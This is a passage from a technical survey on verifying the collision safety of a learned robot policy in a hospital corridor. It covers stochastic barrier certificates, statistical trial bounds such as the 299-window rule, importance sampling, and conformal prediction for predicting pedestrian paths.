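- from near, 0.8925 × 0.002 + 0.10 × 0.010 + 0.0075 × 1 ≈ 0.0103, a rise of 0.0003

So γ = 0.002 and c = 0.0004, and the collision probability within 20 steps is at most 0.002 + 20 × 0.0004 = 0.01, which proves the 1% requirement. The recursion gives 0.0075 for this policy, so the bound is somewhat loose. Changing the certificate's values to 0 for "clear" and 0.0079 for "near" lowers the bound to 0.0079.

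For the original policy, the best bound obtainable this way is 0.0105. The true probability is 0.0099, so the policy meets the requirement, but no single function of the state can prove it with this formula.

### A separate function for each step

The bound is loose because the same function is used whether 20 steps remain or only one. In *Stochastic Barrier Certificates in the Presence of Dynamic Obstacles*, Mazouz, Laurenti and Lahijanian (2026) allow a different function for each number of remaining steps, each with its own permitted rise. They proved by induction that the failure probability is at most the starting value plus the sum of these rises. In the corridor, the probabilities xₖ(s) from the recursion form such a family of functions. They need no rise and give exactly 0.0099. For a continuous system, these probabilities usually cannot be calculated exactly, so the goal is to find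 functions that lie just above them.

The method also covers moving obstacles. One option is to add their positions to the state, which increases the number of variables. The other is to let the unsafe set and the certificate change from step to step. Both options require a known rule for each obstacle's motion, and in the paper's model this rule doesn't depend on what the robot does.

The functions are chosen to be polynomials with unknown coefficients. Each condition then requires some polynomial never to be negative. Writing that polynomial as a sum of squares, as in x² − 2x + 2 = (x − 1)² + 1², proves that it is never negative, and standard optimisation software can search for coefficients that make this possible. The equations of motion must also be polynomial, and the averages over the noise must have exact formulas.

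Searching for all the functions at once can take a lot of computation. In the worst case, the amount grows with the cube of the number of steps and with the cube of the number of terms in each polynomial. A polynomial of degree 4 has up to 15 terms in two variables and 495 in eight, so going from two variables to eight multiplies the worst-case computation by about 36,000. *Scalable Synthesis of Time-Varying Stochastic Control Certificates via Sequential Optimization* (Mazouz, Laurenti and Lahijanian, November 2026) proposed finding the functions one after another. A longer horizon then means more problems to solve, but each stays the same size. The bound may be looser, because the program chooses the early functions before their effect on the final bound at the starting states is known. To reduce this loss, the method samples states that the system is likely to visit, or states spread over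 the whole space, and favours functions that perform well there.

The tests covered systems with one to eight variables. Eight would be just enough for a simple model of a robot and one pedestrian. The work is mostly about designing a controller together with its certificate, but the owner of a learned policy already has a controller and needs to check it.

### Training and checking a neural certificate

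When the policy is a neural network, researchers often train a second network as the certificate. The program of Žikelić and colleagues alternates between a *learner*, which proposes a certificate, and a *verifier*, which checks it:

1. The learner trains a candidate on sampled states. The training penalises values above 1 at starting states, values below 1/(1 − ρ) at unsafe states, and averages that don't fall enough after one step.
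2. The verifier divides the state space into cells and checks the conditions in every cell.
3. If all cells pass, the program reports a guarantee with probability ρ. Otherwise it adds the violating states to the training data, makes the grid finer and starts again.
4. If time runs out first, the program reports "Unknown".

The proof depends only on the verifier. The learner can make mistakes because it estimates averages from random samples of the noise, but a bad candidate fails the verifier's check.

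A cell contains infinitely many states, so testing one point is not enough. For the starting and unsafe states, the verifier passes the whole cell through the network as a set of ranges, as MOSAIC does with policies. This gives guaranteed limits on V within the cell. For the average after one step, it combines the Lipschitz constants of the certificate, the policy and the dynamics, which limit how sharply each can change, into a single number K. It then tests one point s per cell, but demands an extra margin that depends on the cell size τ:

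expected V after one step < V(s) − τK

Suppose K = 20 and τ = 0.01, so the margin is 0.2. If V(s) is 5.0 and the expected next value is 4.7, the condition holds throughout the cell. If the expected next value is 4.9, the test fails, although the certificate may be valid. Reducing τ to 0.004 shrinks the margin to 0.08, and the test succeeds. If the expected next value is 5.1, no finer grid can help, and the learner has to change the certificate.

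The verifier also has to approximate the expected value of V after one step. It splits the noise into small ranges, finds an upper bound on V for each range, multiplies each bound by the probability of its range, and adds the results. The sum is never lower than the true expected value.

The violating states are counterexamples to the certificate. They don't show that the robot would collide if it started there.

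Žikelić and colleagues tested the loop on three problems with two state variables each. Starting from policies with 100 rounds of training, they proved probabilities of up to 93.3% for a simple linear system, 92.1% for a pendulum and 90.4% for steering past two obstacles. When they used policies with only 20 rounds of training and held them fixed, the loop found no certificate for any of the problems. When the learner could also adjust these policies, the loop proved 96.7% for the linear system and 80.9% for the obstacles, but these figures apply only to the adjusted policies.

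*VeRecycle* (2025), a paper on reusing certificates after a system changes, calls such loops the state of the art for neural policies.

### Logarithmic certificates

Even a guarantee of 96.7% allows more than three times the failure probability in the corridor requirement. Higher guarantees are difficult to prove because the certificate has to be steep. If a starting state and an unsafe state are one unit apart, V must rise from at most 1 to at least 1/(1 − ρ) over that distance. Its Lipschitz constant must be at least 99 for a guarantee of 99%, and at least 999,999 for 99.9999%. A steeper certificate needs a larger margin in every cell, and so a finer grid.

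*Policy Verification in Stochastic Dynamical Systems Using Logarithmic Neural Certificates* (Badings, Koops and colleagues, 2024) trains the network to represent V, the logarithm of the certificate, instead. V must be at most 0 at the start and at least ln(1/(1 − ρ)) in the unsafe set. For the same two guarantees, the required increase is only 4.6 and 13.8. The averaging condition still applies to the original certificate, so the verifier has to average e^V, not V. Badings and colleagues proved that a logarithmic certificate that passes their check always yields a valid ordinary one. In their worked example for a guarantee of 99.99%, the grid can be more than 60 times coarser in each dimension, which reduces the number of cells by a factor of over 3,600 when there are two variables.

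They also calculate tighter Lipschitz constants. The usual method multiplies one number per layer, as if the worst case in every layer could happen at once. Their method accounts for how much each neuron affects the next layer and which worst cases can occur together. For a small example network, this reduces the constant from 10 to 4.

| State variables | Test problem | Highest probability verified | Average time |
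|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | Linear system (two layouts), pendulum, collision avoidance | 99.9999% | 42 to 175 seconds |
| 3 | Triple integrator (an extended linear system) | 99.9999% | 8 minutes |
| 3 | Robot moving on a plane | 99.99% | 7 minutes |
| 4 | One preliminary test | 99.99%, in 5 of 10 attempts | Up to 90 minutes |

The policies and certificates were networks with three hidden layers of 128 neurons. Without the two improvements, the same program reached 99.9% on the easier linear system and 80% on the pendulum and collision avoidance, but failed on the harder layout. The learner could adjust the policy in all these tests. The method requires a known, Lipschitz-continuous motion model and bounded noise with a known distribution.

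*Training with Hard Constraints* (2026) describes a method for systems that change continuously over time. The method found certificates for test systems with three to five variables, where an earlier method had found none, but five variables was its limit.

### When the search finds nothing

A valid certificate proves the bound, but the bound may still hold when the search for a certificate fails. For example, the original corridor policy meets its requirement, but no constant-rise certificate can prove that it does. A search can also fail because the polynomial has too few terms, the grid is too coarse, training has stalled, or the policy is unsafe. A report of "Unknown" doesn't distinguish between these causes.

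*Sufficient and Necessary Smooth Barrier-like Conditions for Continuous-Time Stochastic Reach-Avoid Verification* (Xue, 2026) studies systems that must reach a target without leaving a safe region. It proves that a polynomial certificate exists if the probability of success is strictly above the required level from every starting state, the boundaries are smooth, and noise can push the system in every direction. When the equations of motion are also polynomial, sum-of-squares programs will find a certificate once the degree is high enough. A failed search at degree 6 is still inconclusive, because a search at degree 8 might succeed. *Sufficient and Necessary Smooth Barrier-Like Conditions for Continuous-Time Finite-Horizon Safety Verification* (2026) addresses the same problem over a limited time, where a system that meets its requirement may have no certificate under the usual conditions.

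To show that a policy is unsafe, a developer needs a lower bound on the probability of failure, which is a separate proof.

### Longer tasks and value functions

A delivery robot may also have to return to its charger repeatedly, so reaching it once is not enough. Two papers from 2025 extend certificates to such tasks. In *Quantitative Supermartingale Certificates*, Abate, Giacobbe and Roy (2025) split the proof into two parts. One function gives an upper bound on the probability that the system ever leaves some region of states. A second shows that the system completes its task with probability 1 if it stays in that region.

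Their example is a walker on the whole numbers who starts at 10, moves up with probability 0.51 and down with probability 0.49, and stops at 0. The true probability of stopping is about 0.670. The first function gives an upper bound of 0.38 on the probability of reaching 50. The second shows that the walker can't stay between 0 and 50 forever, so the walker stops at 0 with probability at least 0.62. Moving the upper limit from 50 to 100 raises this lower bound to 0.66. They also proved that, for a broad class of tasks, choosing a suitable region can always bring the bound as close to the true probability as desired.

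*Supermartingale Certificates for Quantitative Omega-regular Verification and Control* (Henzinger, Mallik and colleagues, 2025) combines the system with a small state machine that tracks progress on the task, and looks for a certificate for the combination. It tests the method on random walks. Both papers' search programs use polynomial certificates and controllers, so neither method applies directly to a neural policy.

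Reinforcement learning, which trains a policy by trial and error, often also produces a *value function* that can supply a candidate certificate. This function estimates the total future reward from each state, with later rewards counting for less. Suppose a robot earns 1 per step at its goal, where it stays, and each step of delay multiplies a reward by 0.9. The value is 10 at the goal, 9 one step away and 8.1 two steps away. Subtracting each value from 10 gives a candidate certificate that falls as the robot approaches the goal, from 1.9 at two steps away to 1 at one step and 0 at the goal.

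*Value Functions as Supermartingale Certificates* (Abate, Contro and colleagues, 2026) proves that, with suitable rewards, this subtraction always gives a valid certificate if the policy fulfils its task with probability 1. One version of the theorem also requires a limit on the expected time to reach the rewarded states. The result can't yet support a bound such as "at most 1%", since it covers only tasks that succeed with probability 1. The experiments used a small grid world where the value function could be calculated exactly, and PRISM confirmed the results. A network trained on a real robot would only approximate the value function, so a verifier would still have to check it.

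### Unknown noise

All the certificates above require the probability distribution of the noise. An engineer may know the most a wheel can slip but not how often it slips by each amount. *PAC Infinite-Time Safety Guarantees for Stochastic Systems with Unknown Probabilistic Distributions* (Wu, Ong and Xue, 2026) replaces the distribution with measured samples. The method assumes that the equations of motion are known, that the noise stays within a known range and can take any value in it, and that each noise value is independent of the others.

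Their method first looks for a *robust invariant set*, a group of safe states that no possible noise can push the system out of. For a robot, this might be a closed charging bay. It then looks for a polynomial certificate which shows that the system makes progress towards this set for every noise value in the sample. A certificate with m adjustable coefficients could fit the sample by luck, so the number of samples M must satisfy

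M ≥ (2/ε) (ln(1/δ) + m)

With confidence 1 − δ, a new noise value breaks the progress condition with probability at most ε. If the system needs at most K steps to reach the invariant set, it stays safe forever with probability at least (1 − ε)ᴷ.

The published experiments used a confidence of 99.9%. With ε = 0.03, the guarantee is 97% for states one step from the invariant set, 86% for five steps and 63% for fifteen. A degree-4 polynomial in two variables has 15 coefficients, and the computation adds one more unknown, so the formula requires 1,528 samples. To guarantee 99% over 20 steps, ε would have to be about 0.0005, which would take about 91,000 samples. Each sample is a single measurement of the noise, such as one wheel slip, so collecting them is far less work than doing 91,000 test runs.

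Wu and colleagues tested nine mathematical systems with up to six variables. In the six-variable system, 19% of the safe states received a guarantee of at least 80%. In the other eight systems, the share ranged from 43% to 98%.

The corridor robot has no robust invariant set while it is driving, because someone may approach it at any time. A related method in *PAC Finite-Time Safety Guarantees for Stochastic Systems with Unknown Disturbance Distributions* (2026) doesn't need such a set, but covers only a fixed number of steps. Wu and colleagues describe its guarantee as (1 − ε)ᴺ for N steps. At ε = 0.03, the guarantee is 54% over 20 steps and below 5% over 100.

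### Certificates for a robot among people

Certificates avoid a serious weakness of the region-based methods, whose errors accumulate from step to step. The verifier of a neural certificate also uses a grid, but it checks only one step ahead from each cell, so its errors don't grow with the horizon. Anyone with the model can also recheck that a certificate meets the conditions, without knowing how the learner found it.

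Neural certificates are still hard to verify for systems with many variables, because each extra variable multiplies the number of cells in the verifier's grid, as it does in the region-based methods. Polynomial certificates need no grid and have been used on systems with eight variables, but the system's equations must be polynomial or bounded by polynomials. A policy that works from camera images involves far more variables than any of these tests.

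The average after one step also depends on how people move, but a certificate can remain valid when this is somewhat uncertain. The one with γ = 0.002 and c = 0.0004 holds if the robot meets a person with probability at most 5% per step and, when near a person, hits them with probability at most 0.76% and stays near them with probability 10%. If the corridor becomes busier and the robot meets people at 6% of steps, the average from "clear" rises by 0.00048 instead of 0.0004. The bound is then 0.0116, so this certificate no longer proves the 1% requirement.

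## Estimating the collision probability from trials

A developer without a trustworthy model of the corridor can still bound the collision probability with *statistical model checking*. The tester runs the closed loop many times, records whether a collision happened in each run, and calculates from the count how high the true probability could be. This requires no equations of motion and no access to the network's weights. The number of runs needed doesn't depend on the number of state variables, so a policy that works from camera images needs no more runs than one with two inputs.

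For the corridor robot, one trial is a ten-second window that starts with the corridor clear. The result is 1 if the robot collides and 0 if it doesn't. *A Taxonomy of Distance Metrics for Time-Sensitive Importance Splitting* (2026) describes the average of such results as an unbiased estimate of the collision probability, meaning that over many repetitions of the whole test, the estimates would average to the true probability.

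The result depends on where the runs start, as it does with a calculation from a model. *Safe Driving in Occluded Environments* (2025) simulated a car approaching an intersection where a pedestrian might cross, also over ten seconds, and estimated the probability of safety separately for each starting position and speed. The car was safer when it started farther away or at a lower speed.

### Trials without a collision

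Suppose the robot completes n windows without a collision. If its true collision probability per window is p and the windows are independent, the probability of such a clean record is (1 − p)ⁿ. For any robot whose p exceeds the limit ε, this is less than (1 − ε)ⁿ. The tester therefore chooses n large enough that

(1 − ε)ⁿ ≤ δ

With enough trials, a robot whose collision probability exceeds ε passes the test with probability at most δ, so a record with no collisions supports the bound ε with confidence 1 − δ. *SMC-ES* (2026) uses this kind of test in a search for control policies. Its theorem states that the procedure either returns examples of failure or establishes the bound with the chosen confidence.

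Taking logarithms gives n ≥ ln δ / ln(1 − ε). For a 1% limit (ε = 0.01) at 95% confidence (δ = 0.05), the bound is 298.1, so the robot needs 299 collision-free windows. At 95% confidence, n is close to 3/ε when ε is small.

| Limit per window | Confidence | Clean windows needed | Driving time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 95% | 299 | 50 minutes |
| 1% | 99.9% | 688 | 1.9 hours |
| 0.1% | 95% | 2,995 | 8.3 hours |
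| 3.5 in a million | 95% | about 860,000 | about 2,400 hours |

Raising the confidence level takes relatively few additional windows, but a limit ten times stricter takes ten times as many. The last row shows the limit that keeps the risk for an eight-hour shift at 1%.

Those 2,400 hours equal about 300 shifts. A tester could instead count each whole shift as one trial, and would then need 299 shifts without a collision to show that the collision probability is at most 1% per shift. This takes about the same time but requires only the shifts to be independent of one another. It also covers the windows that start with someone already near the robot.

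After only five clean trials, as in *FlashNav*, the 95% upper bound on the failure probability is still 45%.

A robot that meets the requirement can easily fail the test. The original corridor policy has a collision probability of 0.99%, just under the limit, but only a 5% chance of completing 299 windows without a collision. To have a 90% chance, it would need a true collision probability of about 0.035%, roughly 1/28 of the limit.

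### Trials with some collisions

If k of n trials end in a collision, the upper bound is the value of e that solves

Σ C(n, j) eʲ (1 − e)ⁿ⁻ʲ = δ, summed over j from 0 to k

The left side is the probability of seeing k or fewer collisions when the true collision probability is e. If the true probability were any higher, a result this good would have a probability below δ. This value of e is the Clopper–Pearson bound, which reduces to the zero-failure rule when k = 0. *Probabilistic Performance Guarantees for Multi-Task Reinforcement Learning* (Schnitzer, Jackermeier and colleagues, 2026) uses this bound because it keeps its stated confidence for any number of trials, whereas the confidence of the common normal approximation can fall below the stated level in small samples.

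One collision in 299 windows raises the upper bound from 1% to 1.6%. These are the numbers of windows needed to show a limit of 1% with 95% confidence:

| Collisions in the test | Windows needed |
|---|---|
| 0 | 299 |
| 1 | 473 |
| 2 | 628 |
| 3 | 773 |
| 5 | 1,049 |

A longer test that tolerates a few collisions is less likely to fail a good robot. A robot with a true collision probability of 0.35% passes the 299-window test only 35% of the time, but passes the 1,049-window test 83% of the time.

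The tester has to choose the row before starting. Suppose a team plans 299 windows, sees one collision, and then extends the test to 473, hoping to see no more. A robot with a collision probability of exactly 1% would pass this two-stage test 7.6% of the time, so the real confidence is 92.4%, not the reported 95%. Testing successive versions of a policy until one passes causes a similar error.

### Trials that resemble one another

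All these formulas assume that the trials are independent. The robot from the earlier example hits somebody in every window on days when it has a blinded sensor. If that happens one day in twenty, its collision probability is 5%. If the team runs all 299 trials on a single day, the robot has a 95% chance of passing. If the trials were independent, that chance would be about 2 in 10 million.

Even weak correlation between trials reduces how much they show. If every pair of n results has a correlation of r, their average is only as precise as the average of n / (1 + (n − 1)r) independent results. At r = 0.01, 299 trials are about as informative as 75 independent ones, and 75 independent trials without a collision can only support an upper limit of 3.9% on the collision probability. This conversion gives only a rough estimate and doesn't guarantee a valid bound, because the tester seldom knows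 r and can't estimate it from a record without failures.

*The Unnecessity of Assuming Statistically Independent Tests in Bayesian Software Reliability Assessments* (2022) warns that, in the worst case, ignoring even the slightest correlation between failures can lead to dangerously optimistic claims. It instead includes possible dependence in the statistical model and calculates a conservative bound. A simpler remedy is to spread the trials over many days, robots and corridors, and to count each day as one trial if problems tend to last all day.

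### What simulation adds

A simulator can run 860,000 windows without endangering anyone, and it can repeat them after every change to the policy. The resulting bound applies only to the simulated robot among simulated people. More runs make the estimate more precise, but they don't reduce the error caused by differences between the simulation and the real world.

*A Human-Like Pedestrian Model for Automated Driving Simulations* (2026) compared two models of pedestrians crossing a road in CARLA, a driving simulator, using the same environment and test procedure. CARLA's standard pedestrian had a collision in 23.3% of 2,000 runs, and the new model in 7.5% of 10,000. Sampling error is about two percentage points for the first figure and half a point for the second, so nearly all of the gap comes from how the simulated pedestrians behave. Even the lower figure is above real collision rates.

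A small number of real trials can correct a simulator's bias. Badithela, Snyder and colleagues (2025), in *Reliable and Scalable Robot Policy Evaluation with Imperfect Simulators*, developed a method called SureSim for this. The tester draws many situations, simulates all of them, and also runs a random few on the real robot. The estimate is

average simulated result + average of (real result − simulated result) over the paired runs

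Suppose the corridor robot collides in 4% of 2,100 simulated situations. The tester also runs 100 of these situations with the real robot, which collides in six of them, compared with three in simulation. Adding this difference of 3 percentage points to the 4% gives an estimate of 7%. SureSim then calculates a confidence interval that is valid for any number of trials.

The guarantee assumes that all situations are independent draws from the same distribution, that the tester chooses at random which ones to run in the real world, and that the scores lie within known limits. The simulator doesn't have to be accurate, because the correction removes its average error.

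Badithela and colleagues tested the method on a robot arm that picked up about 120 objects, mostly toy kitchen items, and scored it between 0 and 1 for how far it got. With 60 paired trials and 700 extra simulations, the 90% confidence interval for one policy was 0.16 wide, compared with 0.187 from the real trials alone. Matching this precision without simulation would have taken over 25% more real trials. For a second, more general policy, the saving was just over 20%. The extra simulated objects came from a different collection, so the assumption of a single distribution held only approximately.

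The method's savings depend on how well the simulator predicts which situations go well. The correlation between real and simulated scores was 0.72 for the first policy and 0.59 for the second. When Badithela and colleagues restricted the second policy to three easier starting positions, the correlation fell to about −0.05 and the method saved nothing.

The method offers little help with rare collisions. Suppose 100 paired windows show no real or simulated collisions. Collisions that the simulator misses could still occur in up to 3% of real windows, since a robot with that rate has about a 5% chance of completing 100 windows without one. More simulation cannot rule this out. Without further assumptions about the simulator, showing with 95% confidence that the collision rate is at most 1% still takes at least 299 real windows.

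### Making rare collisions more frequent

Even in simulation, very rare failures take many runs to observe. *Failure Probability Estimation for Black-Box Autonomous Systems using State-Dependent Importance Sampling Proposals* (Delecki, Katz and Kochenderfer, 2024) notes that a failure probability of one in a billion may require billions of ordinary runs. *Importance sampling* reduces this number by making dangerous situations more common in the simulation and weighting each run to correct for the change. The weight is the probability of the run's random events in normal operation divided by their probability in the altered simulation.

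Suppose a child runs out of a doorway in one window in 1,000, and the robot hits the child in a tenth of these cases and never collides otherwise. The true collision probability is 0.0001, so ordinary simulation produces one collision per 10,000 runs on average. If the tester makes the child appear in half of all runs, each run with a child gets a weight of 0.001 / 0.5 = 0.002. A thousand runs should then include about 50 collisions, and the estimate is 50 × 0.002 / 1,000 = 0.0001.

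The estimate is unbiased only if every kind of failure that can happen in normal operation can also happen in the altered simulation. If the simulation includes only children in doorways, for example, it will never show the robot hitting someone who steps out of a lift. Testers commonly guard against this by drawing a fixed share of the runs from normal operation, which also prevents any weight from becoming very large.

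Weighted results are no longer simple zeros and ones, so the binomial bound doesn't apply. Dietrich, Krasowski and colleagues (2026), in *Importance Sampling for Statistical Certification of Viable Initial Sets*, derived a replacement:

upper bound = Z + √(2V ln(2/δ) / N) + 7W ln(2/δ) / (3(N − 1))

Here N is the number of runs, Z and V are the average and variance of the weighted results, and W is the largest possible weight. The last term can be large. In the example with the child, where an ordinary run has a weight of about 2, 1,000 runs give an estimate of 0.01% but an upper bound of 1.7% at 95% confidence. A thousand ordinary runs without a collision would give a better bound of 0.3%. The weighted method needs many runs before its guarantee becomes useful.

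Dietrich and colleagues measured the benefit on a simulated car that has to brake behind another car. They started from a set of situations that would be safe if the car could brake at 8 metres per second squared, then simulated a car that could brake at only 3. Of 100 million ordinary runs, 0.845% ended in a collision within ten seconds. The collisions came from a small region at the edge of the set, which their program learned to find and sample more often. With ten times as many runs, the gap between the weighted bound and the true probability shrank to about a tenth of its size, compared with about a third for the ordinary binomial bound.

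The gain was much smaller for a simulated drone with 12 state variables, because the program's estimate of the dangerous region left out some of the failures. After a million runs, the weighted bound was 1.38% and the ordinary bound was 1.43%, while the true probability was about 1.37%.

Long runs are harder still, because the weight of a run is the product of the weights of all its steps, so a few runs can dominate the total. Delecki and colleagues train a network to choose the disturbance at each step based on the current state, so it learns when a push is likely to cause a failure. *Importance splitting*, the subject of *A Taxonomy of Distance Metrics for Time-Sensitive Importance Splitting*, avoids weights by copying runs that come close to a failure. In the corridor, the simulator could save every run in which a person comes within a metre and continue each one many times with different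 random events.

Aviation engineers have used importance sampling to test collision avoidance. According to *Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems* (2025), they simulate more encounters that are likely to end in a near miss and reweight the results. *Behavioral Safety Assessment towards Large-scale Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles* (2025) describes a simulated driving test that multiplies the base probability of each predicted collision type by 3,000.

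The method also works with physical trials if the tester controls the situation. *Policy-Level Recursive Self-Improvement for Embodied AI with a Criticality World Model* (He, Tian and colleagues, 2026) describes 50 trials in which a banana was placed more often in positions where a robot arm was likely to fail. Because the weights were uneven, the trials were only as informative as about 12 equally weighted ones, and the estimated failure rate of 11.2% had a 95% interval from 6.2% to 16.7%.

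A weight is only as accurate as the probabilities used to compute it. If children run out of doorways in three windows per 1,000 instead of the assumed one, the true collision probability in the example is three times the estimate, and adding more runs does not correct the error.

### Results for large robot policies

Trials are the main source of evidence for vision-language-action models, since none of the proof methods has scaled to networks that large. Benchmarks usually count how often such a policy completes its task. *SafeVLA-Bench* (Fan, Xu and colleagues, 2026) also checked whether the runs were safe, for 24 policies in two existing simulated benchmarks. It counted a run as unsafe if it broke any of the rules that applied to the task, of which there were up to eight, such as by exerting a contact force above 200 newtons, moving a bystander object more than 5 millimetres, or tilting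 a carried object more than 15 degrees.

On the tabletop tasks, 15 policies completed more than 90% of their runs, but 18% to 28% of each policy's runs were unsafe. In the kitchen tasks, 38% to 56% of the successful runs broke at least one rule. Policies that succeeded more often were not necessarily safer. Five kitchen policies that faced identical starting situations had success rates from 43% to 82%, but between 49% and 52% of each policy's runs were safe.

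The simulated scenes contain no people, so these figures are not probabilities of colliding with a person. Pushing a salt shaker 6 millimetres counts as unsafe, and some tasks may be almost impossible to complete without breaking a safety rule. In one drawer task, every successful run of every policy broke one. The simulator may also get brief contact forces wrong. In a small test on a real arm, 4 of 26 successful runs (15%) were unsafe, with an exact 95% upper bound of 32%.

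Even so, the results show that a high success rate can't replace a safety figure. They also suggest that the immediate problem for these policies is the failure rate itself, since a team can discover that a policy breaks a safety rule in one run out of five with fewer than 299 trials.

Training can lower the rate of unsafe runs. Fan and colleagues trained one policy to prefer safe successes over unsafe ones from the same starting situation. On 200 new test runs, the share of safe runs rose from 85.0% to an average of 90.8% over three training attempts, while the success rate fell from 99.5% to 98.7%.

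### Guarantees for new places

A hospital that buys the robot wants to know how it will behave in untested corridors. The simplest approach is to draw 299 corridors at random and run one window in each. If none has a collision, the collision probability for one window in a randomly drawn new corridor is at most 1%, with 95% confidence. This is again an average over corridors, so an individual corridor could still be dangerous. Running more windows in the same corridors doesn't add independent trials, because windows in one corridor share its layout and visitors.

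Schnitzer and colleagues give a guarantee that separates the two kinds of chance. They call each setting a *task*, and a policy's performance on a task is its average result there. Their bound concerns the share of new tasks on which performance reaches a chosen level. It takes three steps:

1. The tester draws n tasks at random and runs the policy many times on each.
2. For each task, the tester calculates a lower bound on performance that is correct with probability at least 1 − β.
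3. The tester counts the tasks whose bound falls short of the chosen level. A binomial formula turns this count into a bound for new tasks, allowing for the chance that some of the individual bounds are wrong.

Suppose a manufacturer tests 200 randomly drawn corridors, wants a collision probability of at most 1% in each, and sets β to 0.0001. Each corridor then needs 917 collision-free windows, for a total of about 510 hours of driving. If no collision occurs in any corridor, the theorem gives 99% confidence that at least 93% of new corridors meet the limit. It gives no upper bound on the collision probability in the other 7%.

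In experiments with a grid world, two simulated walking robots and a navigation task, the certified shares never exceeded those measured in 10 million runs per environment, and were usually close to them. The certified shares apply only if new tasks come from the same distribution as the tested ones. This may not be true when moving from simulated to real tasks, a step Schnitzer and colleagues leave to future work.

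*From Global to Local* draws random *states* instead. Its example is a simulated race between two drones, with 12 state variables. The program draws 158 states from a small ball near the edge of a region it has already certified, then simulates the learned policy from each. If any run fails, the program shrinks the ball to exclude that state and draws a new sample. Once all 158 runs succeed, at most 10% of the states in the ball are unsafe, with 99.9% confidence.

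This confidence applies to a single test of a fixed ball. Shrinking the ball and retesting until a sample contains no unsafe states raises the same problem as extending a trial after a collision, and the paper leaves a guarantee for the whole procedure to future work. The 10% refers to states drawn at random from the ball, and the paper notes that its bounds don't apply to the states the drone reaches in flight. If the policy tends to steer the drone into the unsafe states, the failure rate in a race could be far above 10%.

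### When the robot's work differs from the trials

Every bound in this section holds for the distribution that produced the trials. Suppose the corridor robot passes its 299 windows, but only 30 of them took place during visiting hours, when the corridor is crowded. If the hospital then decides to use the robot only during visiting hours, the 30 clean windows support a limit of 9.5%, about ten times the 1% limit from all 299.

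If no situation is more than w times as likely in use as in the trials, the collision probability in use is at most w times the probability in the trials. Visiting hours made up a tenth of the trials but make up all of the robot's work, so w is 10 and the 1% limit becomes 10%. The rule assumes that the robot behaves the same way in each situation as it did in the trials. If a situation never occurred in the trials, such as a wet floor, w is infinite and there is no bound, even after a hundred thousand windows without a collision in dry corridors.

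The tester can account for known differences by running a separate test for each condition. For example, the tester needs 368 collision-free windows in quiet hours and another 368 in visiting hours to bound the collision probability at 1% in each, with 95% confidence that both bounds are correct. The number of conditions grows quickly when crowd density, lighting, floor surface and time of day all vary, and the tester has to identify each condition in advance.

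Trials should test the effect of crowd density separately. In *A Human-Like Pedestrian Model for Automated Driving Simulations*, collisions became more frequent as traffic grew denser, although the pedestrian model stayed the same. After the trials, people may also learn to expect the robot to stop and so walk closer to it, which would change the distribution of encounters.

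## Guarantees among people who react to the robot

People are the hardest part of the corridor to model. A visitor may stop to read a sign, turn back, or step aside because the robot is coming. A transition table or a certificate needs a probability for each of these actions.

*Conformal prediction* takes any program that predicts where people will walk, measures how wrong the program was on recorded paths, and converts those errors into a distance that the robot must keep from the predicted path. The guarantee still holds if the program is crude, such as one that assumes everyone walks straight on at the same speed, but the robot must then keep a larger distance.

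### From recorded paths to a radius

The simplest version has four steps:

1. Record N walking paths that played no part in training the predictor.
2. Predict each path from its start. The largest distance between the predicted and the actual position at any step is the path's *score*.
3. Sort the scores from smallest to largest and take the kth as the radius, where k = ⌈(N + 1)(1 − ε)⌉. The brackets mean rounding up, and ε is the failure bound.
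4. When a new person appears, predict their path and keep the robot outside a tube of this radius around it.

Suppose the developer of the corridor robot records 99 paths and sets a failure bound of 5%. Then k = ⌈100 × 0.95⌉ = 95, so the radius is the 95th smallest score, say 0.9 metres. If the robot touches a person when their centres are 0.6 metres apart, it has to stay at least 1.5 metres from the predicted position at every step. As long as the person stays within 0.9 metres of the prediction, the two can't collide.

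The proof is a counting argument. The new person's path also has a score, which is not yet known. This score is equally likely to have any rank from 1st to 100th among the 100 scores. The person stays inside the tube if the rank is from 1st to 95th, which has a probability of 95%.

The corridor requirement of 1% needs at least 99 paths. With 99, the formula gives k = 99, so the radius is the largest score in the sample. With 98, k would still be 99, but there would be only 98 scores, so no finite radius would provide the guarantee. The limit of 3.5 in a million per window, which keeps the risk for a whole shift at 1%, would require about 288,000 paths.

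In *Safe Planning in Dynamic Environments using Conformal Prediction*, Lindemann, Cleaveland and colleagues (2022) planned routes among pedestrians using a separate radius for each future step. This makes the tube narrow for the next half second, when predictions are good, and wider further ahead. The drawback is that the method uses Boole's inequality, which divides the total failure bound among the steps. With 20 steps and a total bound of 1%, each step gets 0.05%, which requires at least 1,999 recorded paths. When several people are present, the score can be the largest prediction error among them, so that the guarantee covers everyone at once.

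Their planner also replans at every step from people's latest positions. In a simulation with three pedestrians, they set the failure bound to 5%, and the tubes contained the actual paths in 498 of 500 new scenes. A simulated car crossing an intersection with four pedestrians broke its distance limit in 1 of 100 runs. The proof does not fully cover the car, because Lindemann and colleagues used the smallest of several calculated radii and let the planner break the distance limit when it found no other solution.

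The guarantee assumes that a route outside the tube exists. In a corridor 2.4 metres wide, the robot can't pass a person in the middle at a distance of 1.5 metres. If the robot stops and the person's predicted path leads past it, the robot is inside the tube and the guarantee no longer holds.

### Exchangeability and confidence

The counting argument requires *exchangeability*, meaning that every order of the 100 paths is equally probable. If someone shuffled the paths, the way people walk in them wouldn't help anyone pick out the new one. Independent recordings made under unchanged conditions meet this requirement, but recordings made at night don't if the robot will work during visiting hours.

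The 5% is also an average over the sets of paths that the developer might have recorded. By chance, a set may contain mostly people who walk predictably, which makes the radius too small. With 99 paths and k = 95, the true probability of leaving the tube exceeds 5% for about 44% of possible sets. A developer who wants 95% confidence in the 5% bound has to use the 98th smallest score instead of the 95th.

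Cherenson and Panagou (2026) choose the rank in this stricter way in *Distributed Interactive Conformal Prediction for Multi-Agent Systems*. Their method requires independent paths from a single distribution, a stronger assumption than exchangeability. A 1% bound with 95% confidence requires at least 299 paths. This equals the number of collision-free windows in the earlier trial because both numbers come from (1 − ε)ⁿ ≤ δ.

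### How a new policy invalidates the radius

Lindemann and colleagues assume that the robot's movements don't affect how people walk. They consider this approximately true of a car that drives cautiously, but note that the assumption may fail when a robot comes too close to a pedestrian.

Suppose the developer recorded the 99 paths while a slow policy kept the robot near the wall, and 60 of them had scores above 0.5 metres. A new policy drives faster down the middle, and everyone strays 0.4 metres further from the predicted line. About 60% of people then leave the 0.9-metre tube, instead of 5%. Many of them will be moving to avoid the robot, so this is not a 60% collision rate, but the guarantee no longer limits how many people step into the robot's path.

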